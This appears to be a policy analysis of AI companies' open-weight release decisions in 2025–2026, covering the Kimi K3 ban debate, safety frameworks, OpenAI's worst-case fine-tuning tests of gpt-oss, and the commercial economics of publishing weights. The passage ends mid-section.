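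R1 had less visible effect on Google and Anthropic. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and kept Gemini closed, as it had the year before. Amodei responded to R1 with an essay calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China. In 2023 he had asked the Senate to secure the chip supply chain, so the essay too developed an existing position. By July 2025 he was calling open source a red herring.

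On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan described open models as valuable to start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and as geostrategically valuable because they could become global standards. It recommended easier access to computing for start-ups and academics, and left developers to choose between open and closed releases.

The Trump administration's plan was therefore friendlier to open models than the NTIA had been a year before, but the first two companies to act afterwards went in different directions. A week after the plan, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The week after that, OpenAI released gpt-oss and presented it as a response to the plan. OpenAI had announced the model in March and postponed it twice, so the plan cannot have been the original reason for the release. The plan made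 publishing weights more popular in Washington, but it gave companies little compensation for releasing the weights of a valuable model.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model anyone could download, on 16 July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, ranked it among the most capable models, open or closed. With R1, a Chinese laboratory had already come close to the American leaders. Moonshot did so with K3 after American companies had spent another year and a half trying to stay ahead.

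The next day President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" and presented China as the defender of openness. This was awkward for American companies, which had been describing open models as a way to spread democratic values.

The US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack and partly to preserve the American lead (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build K3. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft.

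These complaints call for different remedies. Amodei pointed out that month that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to stop hackers. If Moonshot unlawfully copied an American model, penalizing Moonshot would make more sense than banning every Chinese model. Axios reported that some advocates of openness feared officials would treat all distillation as theft, and so restrict even models that their developers had built independently.

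A ban would also have affected many Americans who had nothing to do with either problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, thought K3 was exceptionally good at design and welcomed the "price pressure" that Chinese models put on American ones.

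### How much do people use Chinese models?

The most recent measure is OpenRouter's August 2026 ranking of models by the number of tokens they process. Mozilla found that seven of the top ten were Chinese models with open weights.

The ranking counts real use, which makes it better evidence than downloads, but it excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run a Chinese model on their own computers. Developers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most customers. Counting tokens also favours models that write at length before answering. The share of tokens processed by the seven models in the top ten could be well above or below 70%, because the first model on the list may process many times as many as the tenth.

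The figures show that Chinese companies were well ahead of American ones in open models among developers who could choose freely, but not that most AI use had moved to Chinese models. A year after gpt-oss, OpenAI's hope that the world would build on American open models had not come true on this measure.

### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft organised. The letter begins with the history of open-source software, which now runs much of the internet and many US military systems. It argues that America will lead in AI by getting it into every part of the economy rather than by having the single best model.

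Their economic case was that open weights let an organisation use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. Open weights also let companies compete in hosting and adapting models as well as developing them, and make customers less dependent on one supplier. Anthropic's customers had seen the danger of such dependence in June, when the government's order took Claude Fable 5 offline. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought this episode made the industry's fear of a clampdown reasonable.

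On safety, the signatories admitted that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They answered that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", which could be breached or go wrong in ways outsiders could not detect. Amodei disputed their other two claims, about safeguards and defence. The argument about single points of failure is stronger, but it supports having several suppliers, which could include several closed ones.

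They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that unlawful copying of closed models was a legitimate concern that needed targeted rules.

The list of signatories grew quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Signatories |
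|---|---|
| 24 July | About 25, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic |
| 25–26 July | OpenAI, Google and dozens of others join |
| 2 August | 235 |
| 3 August | More than 270, still without Anthropic |

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* observed that this left Anthropic alone defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depended on. Many of the other signatories had an obvious interest in open models. As Forlini pointed out, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and companies like Replit build products on them.

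### Why could OpenAI sign?

OpenAI signed the letter even though, according to Axios, it and Anthropic were warning policymakers in Washington that week about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI also complained about distillation, which the letter defended. Brockman told journalists on 23 July that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban.

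The letter was broad enough for OpenAI to sign without withdrawing any earlier statement. The signatories opposed only premature restrictions and left room for action against unlawful distillation. They did not mention China or Chinese models, though these were the reason for the dispute, and they did not promise to publish any weights themselves. A company could sign to keep Kimi K3 available, or only to protect American open models.

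OpenAI's spokesperson made a similar argument that week, telling Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", but added that it showed the need for a national framework that would let the government "evaluate new models quickly". The signatories instead wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The difference matters because open weights can't be recalled after harm has been demonstrated, while an evaluation before release could prevent that harm. OpenAI had not explained how its framework would work, so it could have meant anything from a brief check to a requirement to get permission.

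OpenAI also had a reason, largely separate from open models, to oppose a ban. Brockman said the company had worked "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June. The release came weeks after officials had effectively forced Anthropic's models off the market. Forlini suggested that OpenAI might be worried about the government deciding which models companies could offer. If so, it had good reason to object even when a competitor's models were the first at risk.

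The signature is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind about open weights. OpenAI also still differed from Anthropic on regulation, despite their joint warnings. That same week, OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that lacked several requirements in the version Anthropic supported, including independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months.

Employees did not always share their companies' priorities. On 28 July more than a thousand people from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a petition. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI research carried out by AI. The petition is compatible with the letter, since someone could want both slower progress at the frontier and open access to less advanced models. But anyone trying to control the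 pace would have to consider open weights, because a laboratory that had agreed to slow down could not slow the people who had already downloaded its models.

### What the government did next

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, and that officials would look into them in the coming weeks. But there were no detailed safety standards for American models either. By 28 July the administration was close to finishing a voluntary process for companies to submit their most advanced models for review before release, though Forlini noted that nobody knew how the government would enforce it. Officials had already put pressure on Anthropic without a formal process.

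A voluntary review could work for a company that sells its models in the United States and wants good relations with the government, but it gives Washington much less influence over Moonshot, which can publish its weights from Beijing.

The talk of a ban does not appear to have led to one by early December 2026. Chinese models still dominated OpenRouter's ranking in August, and in October Meta was still comparing Muse Spark Open with Kimi K3.

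The July dispute also had little clear effect on what the four companies published. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and its executives stressed the need for American open models that autumn, but the company had already said in April that it hoped to open later versions of Muse. Google had also moved Gemma to a permissive licence in April. OpenAI signed the letter but did not then release a new general-purpose open model. Anthropic refused to sign and kept Claude closed.

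## Did the companies' safety rules decide what they released?

All four companies have safety frameworks, which are written rules for handling dangerous abilities. These rules led OpenAI to test gpt-oss thoroughly in 2025 and slowed the launch of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. But there seems to be no documented case of a framework stopping a company from publishing weights it otherwise wanted to publish.

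### What the frameworks require

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and replaced it with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026.

Under each framework, the company names a few kinds of catastrophe, tests whether a model would help someone cause one, and adds protections if it would. The frameworks differ in what they require for open weights.

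| Framework | Level that triggers action | What the company must do | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | "High", such as giving novices real help in making a known biological threat | Add safeguards before release, and during development at the next level, "Critical" | Same levels, but with tests of hostile fine-tuning for gpt-oss |
| Meta, 2025 | "High" | "Do not release" | Assess the risk of the planned form of release |
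| Meta, 2026 | "High", meaning that the model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Release only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" | Also test against people who retrain the model |
| Google, 2025 | A "critical capability level", such as helping attackers with limited resources cause severe harm | Protect the weights and approve the safeguards before general release | No separate level |
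| Anthropic, 2025 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | Add protections against misuse and against theft of the weights | No separate level |

Anthropic's policy comes closest to ruling out open weights for dangerous models, because it requires the company to protect those models' weights from theft, which would be pointless if anyone could download them. Google's framework also calls for stronger security as models become more dangerous, and Google warned in the first version that releasing weights may let people remove a model's safeguards.

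Meta's rules changed less than their new wording suggests. "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and "Stop", the instruction for the most dangerous models, became "Develop with Mitigations", but in 2025 Meta already planned to reduce the risk of such models to a moderate level. Meta also made it easier for a model to count as high risk. It used to ask mainly whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it asks whether the model would "substantially contribute to" one. More models should therefore reach the high level, but Meta can still release them if it is satisfied with its safeguards.

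Meta's 2026 framework is stricter about open weights than about most closed models. For a closed model, Meta tests its safeguards against attackers who can only send prompts. Before publishing weights, it must also consider attackers who can train the model further, and give the model extra training in the dangerous subject to see how capable it could become. Meta applies the same rule to an API that allows fine-tuning. This makes sense because its customers can change the model too, although Meta could still close their accounts.

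Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk makes the final decision. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the laboratory that builds the models, so one person can weigh both the danger of a release and its commercial value. Meta said its decisions may depend on factors outside the framework.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI has given the fullest public account of how a company applied its safety rules to open weights. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused dangerous requests, which describes only the version they published. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if someone altered it.

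They imagined an attacker with technical skill and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They made a version of the model that no longer refused requests, trained it further in biology and hacking, and gave it tools such as a web browser. They did not test whether it could improve AI systems, the third danger in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far from the High level there.

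They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below High in both subjects. For biology, they also compared it with the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point ahead on one test, behind on three | Generally the best, and clearly ahead on one test |
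| Four biology tests with SecureBio, a non-profit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Behind | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

The altered model answered written questions about biological threats better than human experts did, but it was worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. That skill matters because a person following written instructions still has to work out why an experiment failed. Most of the tests substituted harmless tasks for dangerous ones, so the scores are only indirect evidence of what an attacker could do.

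OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss on about half its usual amount of some biology-related data. This appears to have made little difference, since o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without the reduction, did about as well as gpt-oss on the biology tests once it too had stopped refusing. Removing the data altogether might have had more effect.

Extra training in hacking hardly helped. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, and knowing more about computer security did not fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one breaking into a company's live network would probably be noticed long before then.

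The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not advance it substantially. They wrote that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model". Because OpenAI could not intervene after publishing the weights, they had put more emphasis than in earlier releases on what other models could already do.

The evaluation organisation METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the work. OpenAI reported receiving 22 recommendations and acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. Among other things, the reviewers wanted a test of laboratory skills that the model could not have seen in training. OpenAI built one from 52 procedures that scientists had used and that were not available online.

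The researchers did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so they may have underestimated what a better-equipped attacker could do with gpt-oss.

The choice of o3 for comparison is a larger problem. OpenAI itself had decided that o3 was below High. In July 2025, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. An open model about as good as o3 may therefore have been only slightly below the level at which OpenAI would have needed safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

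### The comparison with models already available

The comparison with other open models relies on the idea of marginal risk, which Meta had urged the US government to adopt in 2024. The idea is that releasing a model adds little risk if equally dangerous models are already freely available.

However, each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose experts would consider any model scoring 80 on some biology test too dangerous to publish, and the best open model scores 60. A company publishes one that scores 64 and argues, correctly, that four extra points make little difference. The next company compares its own model, which scores 68, with that one and publishes it. After five such releases the best open model scores 80, although no company added more than four points.

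Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels", and wanted developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its added risk over existing open models. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss, comparing it with o3, the High level and rival open models.

But OpenAI can also change its fixed levels. When it revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment publicly, and to make it only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The argument about marginal risk could apply again here, because once a rival has published a dangerous model, a second one may well appear to add little risk.

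Meta's 2026 framework handles the problem better, at least on paper. Meta counts only catastrophes that people could not cause with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". It also considers whether a model would make a cyberattack much cheaper than it would be without advanced AI. A powerful Chinese model therefore shouldn't make Meta's own look safer. The old phrase "uniquely enable" was easier to abuse, because a company could have argued that its model was not unique if another could do the same thing.

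A fixed level also has a drawback. If Kimi K3 could already help someone make a weapon, Meta might have to withhold an equally capable model even though criminals could use Kimi K3 instead. But the fixed level would at least stop Meta from being the first to publish such a model, and the first release would do the most harm.

### Meta's evidence for Muse Spark Open

Meta has published much less about how it judged the safety of Muse Spark Open. This is a serious gap given the model's history. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, released with the closed model in April 2026, found that the model's chemical and biological abilities were likely to reach the high-risk level before safeguards. Meta added several layers of protection and used the model in its own assistant, as its framework allowed.

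Six months later Meta gave a descendant of that model extra safety training and published the weights as Muse Spark Open. Meta reported "strong safeguards" and said the model met the thresholds in the company's safety rules, by then called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement contained no safety scores. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report later.

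*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the model card, which describes the extra training as a way to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without outside filters. Lambert estimated that this training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only about one point. Meta also recommended that developers add their own guardrails, but an attacker would leave these out.

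Under the April framework, a high-risk model could be released with open weights only if its safeguards reduced the risk to a moderate level even against people able to retrain it. As one example of adequate safeguards for biology, Meta described a model that responds safely to at least 80% of a set of questions about hazardous work, and to at least 40% when users try common tricks to get around its refusals. Those figures are much less informative for an open model than for a closed one, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

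Meta could have met its own standard more convincingly by showing that Muse Spark Open was not dangerous even after hostile training, as OpenAI tried to show for gpt-oss. It may have run such tests, and it may also have found that the April rating was too cautious, since it had described the high level only as likely. But Meta didn't explain in the announcement how a model whose ancestor probably reached the high level became safe enough to publish.

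Comparisons with available models only partly support Meta's case. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open below Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, another Chinese open model, in overall performance. But a model can be weaker overall but stronger in biology, much as the original Muse Spark was behind at coding but ahead on medical questions. To show that Muse Spark Open added little biological risk, Meta would need to compare it with Kimi K3 on biology.

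### Has a framework ever kept weights from release?

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a framework affecting the launch of a major model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had concluded that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

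OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to do more safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It launched the model on 3 September for a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use the most powerful hacking abilities. The rules therefore affected a product OpenAI wanted to sell, although they delayed it by weeks at most.

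OpenAI could not have imposed these limits on people who had downloaded the weights. Its framework would almost certainly have ruled out an open release of Astra. But OpenAI did not have to decide this, because it had kept its flagship language models closed for years and does not appear to have considered publishing this one.

o3 is a better test of what the framework explains. OpenAI rated it below High in both biology and cybersecurity, and it published gpt-oss partly because that model was no more dangerous overall. Yet it kept o3 closed. It might have found o3 too dangerous if it had given it the same hostile training as gpt-oss, but it does not seem to have given this as its reason. A wish to go on selling o3 is a simpler explanation.

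Google and Anthropic also kept models closed when their safety rules did not require it. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical capability level, though it had come close enough in cybersecurity to set off an early warning. Anthropic placed its 2023 Claude models below the level at which its stronger protections begin. It first applied those protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. The policy gives Anthropic a good reason not to release that model's weights, but the company was already keeping weaker models closed.

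The first Muse Spark is the best candidate for a model whose weights were withheld because of a safety framework. Meta rated it as probably high risk in biology, and its rules required stronger evidence for releasing open weights than for releasing a closed model. At the launch, Meta also said it hoped to open later versions. It may have wanted to release Muse Spark's weights but been unable to make the safeguards strong enough in time, though it has not said so. Zuckerberg later linked the return to open models to the new laboratory being up and running, a reason unrelated to biological risk.

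Meta has been no more specific about Muse Wonder. When it launched the model in October 2026, it did not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Neither the launch announcement nor Wang's later remark about safety and capabilities tied the decision to a particular threshold.

A company that had withheld a model because of its framework would have good reason to say so, since this would show critics that the rules had consequences. The lack of any such announcement is some evidence that this hasn't happened, but not strong evidence, because a framework can also have a less visible effect earlier on. A company may never build an open model that it expects to fail the tests.

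That may be partly why OpenAI has not published a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues predicted in 2025 that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that developers would then need new methods to release them safely. A successor good enough to interest customers in late 2026 might well reach that level after hostile fine-tuning, so OpenAI would need safeguards that still work after it. The successor might also take sales from OpenAI's paid models. OpenAI has not said which of these problems, if either, is holding it back.

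## How far does commercial strategy explain the positions?

Commercial interest fits more of the four companies' decisions about weights than either of the other two explanations usually offered. It fits two decisions less well. Meta closed Muse Spark while the model trailed its rivals, and Anthropic kept Claude closed when it had hardly any revenue to protect. In several other cases, commercial interest and safety both favoured the same decision, so the decision alone is not enough to tell which of them mattered.

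### What a company gains from a free model

Companies were giving software away long before they had language models. According to *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), economists usually explain this by saying that free software draws customers to something else the company sells. The two products are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, like printers and ink. When printers get cheaper, people buy more of them and then need more ink.

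A language model's complement might be a cloud service, a phone, an advertising business or a chip. A Letter a Day, a business newsletter, cites Nvidia's $26 billion investment in open-weight models and argues that the money closed laboratories make from their models doesn't go towards Nvidia's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are big Nvidia customers themselves, so this overstates the conflict. But both are trying to depend on Nvidia less, partly by building their own chips, and Forlini suggests that people who run open models could eventually become Nvidia's main customers.

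A free model can also become a technical standard. Once many developers have built on it, more tools work with it and more engineers know its quirks, which makes the next version easier to adopt. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the experience a business gains with a model as a form of lock-in, since a business that switches has to learn much of it again. But the paper also points out that whatever a developer publishes may help its customers adapt a rival's model.

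In one mathematical model, a developer's best policy on openness depends on how much customers learn from using its AI model. If they learn little, the developer can't keep them for long, so it publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. If they learn more, keeping them becomes worthwhile, and the developer publishes less to make leaving harder. If they learn a great deal, that experience is enough to keep them, so the developer can cut its fee and open up again, though not completely. The theory includes only one established developer, one customer and one later rival, and its definition of openness covers documentation and tools as well as weights. It shows that a company can become more or less open without any change in its principles, but it doesn't predict what Meta will do next.

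Both Sutskever and Zuckerberg thought openness also helped with hiring, and in a 2022 email Altman proposed a free model partly to make it harder for new laboratories to raise money.

The company may also learn from what outsiders do with its model. Habibi found that researchers who worked on language models became significantly more active after Meta released LLaMA. In *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026), Jamison and Yu tried to measure this kind of benefit, using 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. They estimated that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its cost, and concluded that companies must be expecting to recover the rest later through better models. Having a hundred more developers build on one model was associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in the quality of the next, on a scale from 0 to 1.

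The study's conclusion depends on the assumption that companies choose how open to be by maximising long-run profit. If Zuckerberg published Llama partly because he believed in open models, or Altman published gpt-oss partly to please Washington, the calculation would treat those motives as expected profit too. The study is therefore better evidence that openness rarely recovers its costs immediately than that it is profitable in the long run.

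### What it gives up

The main cost of publishing a model is lost fees. Suppose that publishing any model costs its developer 30% of the fees it earns from selling access to that model, and brings $0.5 billion in benefits. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any of the four companies.

| Billions of dollars | Large seller's best model | Small seller's model | Large seller's older model |
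|---|---|---|---|
| Access fees before release | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fees lost | 3 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Other benefits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net result | −2.5 | +0.44 | +0.35 |

The large seller loses $2.5 billion by publishing its best model but can gain $0.35 billion by publishing an older one. The small seller gains $0.44 billion by publishing a model that might be just as good as the large seller's best. With these numbers, releasing a model is profitable whenever it earns less than about $1.7 billion.

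The third column probably overstates the gain. Outsiders will be less interested in an old model, so the other benefits may be well below $0.5 billion. Some customers may also decide that the free old model is good enough and stop paying for the new one. If the large seller lost 3.5% of its $10 billion that way, the gain would disappear.

Companies also have to consider future fees. A start-up with a promising model may have almost no sales this year but still stand to lose a lot of fees over the next five.

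Habibi's data on major releases broadly fit this reasoning. A model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open for each additional 10 points by which it beat the best existing open model on a 100-point benchmark. Profit-making companies were less likely than other organisations to publish their models, but the largest technology companies were about 20% more likely than other companies to do so. These large companies have more products that a better model can improve, and they depend less on selling the model itself.

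### Where the four companies' money comes from

The accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show how much the companies' financial positions differ. The figures for Google's parent company, Alphabet, come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta's total comes from Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), while its advertising figure, from PPC Land, is for the previous quarter. Anthropic's revenue figure comes from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

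| Company | Quarterly revenue | Main sources | Income that publishing its best model would threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | Search ($63.4 billion) and cloud ($30.7 billion) | Gemini subscriptions and part of the cloud business |
| Meta | $64.6 billion | Advertising ($59.4 billion in the second quarter) | Muse subscriptions and API sales, both new |
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion | Access to Claude | Most of its revenue |
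| OpenAI | Does not publish quarterly accounts | ChatGPT and its API | Much of its revenue |

Google has more to lose from releasing open weights than it did when it launched Gemma. Its cloud revenue doubled in the year to September 2026, and the cloud division's operating profit more than tripled, to $11.1 billion. Not all of that income comes from Gemini, because Google Cloud also rents computers to customers who run other models. But Google now looks somewhat less like Meta and more like a company that sells AI.

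Meta would still be one of the world's most profitable advertising businesses if it earned nothing from Muse, so its decision to withhold the weights of Muse Spark needs more explanation than OpenAI's decision to withhold those of GPT-4. Meta's new products may still matter to its plans. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent by October, two months after the launch.

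If Anthropic and OpenAI both published the weights of their best models, Anthropic might lose a larger share of its income. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* describes Anthropic's growth as mostly corporate and quotes a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. Few people who pay for a chatbot app would download the weights instead, but a company with its own engineers could run the model itself or buy the same model from a cheaper host. Anthropic also has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on.

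### How much do customers pay for a closed model?

The fullest evidence on prices is Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), a study of OpenRouter usage from May to September 2025.

| Open models on OpenRouter, 2025 | Average |
|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 21% |
| Share of revenue | 4% |
| Price compared with closed models | 16% |
| Score on difficult science questions compared with closed models | 90% |

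In one week that September, the main closed developers' models brought in $4.2 million through OpenRouter, while the main open developers' models brought in $142,000. Competition between hosts helps explain the price gap, since sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 but only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

Many customers chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that these customers would have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025 if they had all switched. That figure is uncertain because it is based on data from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market, and accounts only for price and test scores. A bank may reasonably pay more for a supplier it trusts, or for a model it has already spent months testing.

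These results don't show that a developer would lose few customers by publishing its weights, because the customers were choosing between different models. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, a rival host could sell access to Claude at a lower price, and customers could save money without giving up a familiar model.

Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports a later snapshot in which open-weight models processed 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter. If they still cost about a sixth as much per token as closed models, they would have earned only about a quarter of the revenue. Those numbers might please a company that measures success by influence, but probably not one that has to pay for training out of its sales.

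Meta can pay for training with its advertising income. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi writes that industrial policy probably supports some of the Chinese open laboratories, though outsiders can't tell how much. He adds that if the accusations of distillation are right, open models rely largely on work that closed laboratories paid for.

### How long does a lead last?

A closed model is worth most while nobody can download an equally good one, and that period is short. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in ability was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

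The gap between open and closed models is wider in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These are averages across tests, and a company with an unusually good model might stay ahead for longer, but they help explain why a company might sell its newest model and give away the previous one. Once a free rival has caught up, the old model earns less, so the company gives up less revenue by publishing it. Zuckerberg wrote in his August essay that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people want the most advanced model they can get. He was arguing against policies that would delay American releases,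 as PPC Land explains, but the same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to publish its best weights.

The lag also matters for safety. Defenders might need a year to prepare for a new hacking ability. If one American company withholds its weights for that year but someone else publishes a similar model after six months, defenders get only six months.

### Can openness make large companies stronger?

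In "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters", published in Nature in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that a few companies control what is needed to build and deploy AI on a large scale, especially computing power, data and skilled labour. In their view, giving models away doesn't necessarily weaken the largest companies, because being able to reuse and adapt a free model doesn't let outsiders compete with the company that made it.

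They also argued that companies can benefit directly from their own openness. Developers who learn free toolkits such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow produce work that fits easily into those companies' systems, and the companies can adopt the best of it without having paid for it. Large companies can also cite their openness when they ask governments for lighter rules.

The argument is strong on who can afford to train a leading model, and it fits Zuckerberg's account of what Meta gained from work done outside the company. It is weaker as a prediction about open models. Llama did not secure Meta's position, as Chinese developers took many of Llama's users within two years and Meta had to rebuild its AI division. The competition among hosts that Nagle and Yue describe has also made prices much lower for customers.

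Interconnects takes a middle view, expecting a few frontier laboratories to dominate their market as a few large companies dominate cloud computing, while open models create more total value but spread it over many businesses. If that is right, publishing weights spreads the profits from using AI more than it spreads the ability to build it. A company as large as Google could do well in both markets.

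### Testing the explanations

Each explanation makes a different prediction about which models a company will publish.

If commercial strategy explains the positions, a company publishes a model when it expects the benefits to exceed the current and future fees it would lose. Its policy should then change when its products or market position change.

A company that decides whether to release weights on safety grounds should consider how much harm people could do with them, regardless of what the model earns. It should withhold a dangerous model even if it could not sell it, but it has little reason to withhold one that is weaker in every dangerous subject than models people can already download.

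The third explanation is competition with China. If it is correct, American companies should have published more weights after DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025, and their free models should be good enough to win users from Chinese ones. But companies can also cite China as a reason to withhold weights, since Chinese laboratories can use whatever is published. The explanation can't be tested if it accounts for both publishing and withholding, so the table uses only the argument that companies have made for publishing.

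| Decision | Business | Safety | Competition with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps GPT-3 closed, 2020 | Fits: it had an API to sell | Fits: it feared misuse | No bearing |
| Anthropic keeps Claude closed, 2023 | Partly: it had little revenue yet | Fits: it feared more powerful open models | No bearing |
| Google publishes Gemma but not Gemini, 2024 | Fits: Gemini was the paid product | Fits: Gemma was weaker | Little bearing |
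| Meta publishes Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Fits: it had few fees to lose | Partly: it thought openness safer on balance | Partly: it made the argument before R1 |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, 2025 | Fits: customers were using rivals' open models | Fits: tests found little added danger | Fits |
| Meta keeps Muse Spark closed, April 2026 | Partly: the model trailed its rivals | Partly: Meta thought it probably high-risk in biology | Does not fit |
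| Meta publishes Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Fits: it had better models to sell | Partly: it published little evidence at launch | Fits |
| Google and Anthropic still withhold old models, late 2026 | Partly: release might pay, but would reveal designs | Does not fit well | Does not fit |

Competition with China is the weakest explanation. It has no bearing on the early decisions and can't explain why Meta closed its best model when Chinese open models were doing so well. It probably did affect the timing of gpt-oss. It also gave Meta a politically attractive reason to return to open models, though Meta had commercial reasons as well.

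Commercial strategy at least partly fits every row in the table, but this is weak evidence that it explains the positions. Outsiders don't know how much a company expects to gain or lose from a release, so a critic can usually suggest numbers that would make its decision profitable. The rows that commercial strategy fits only partly are therefore more useful than the ones it fits easily.

### Why did Meta close a model that was behind?

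A company that trails its competitors has fewer sales to lose by publishing its weights. By that reasoning, Meta should have published Muse Spark's weights at once, much as it had done with Llama's. Veiga reports that in October 2026 Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", which implies that he did not think Muse Spark had reached the frontier in April.

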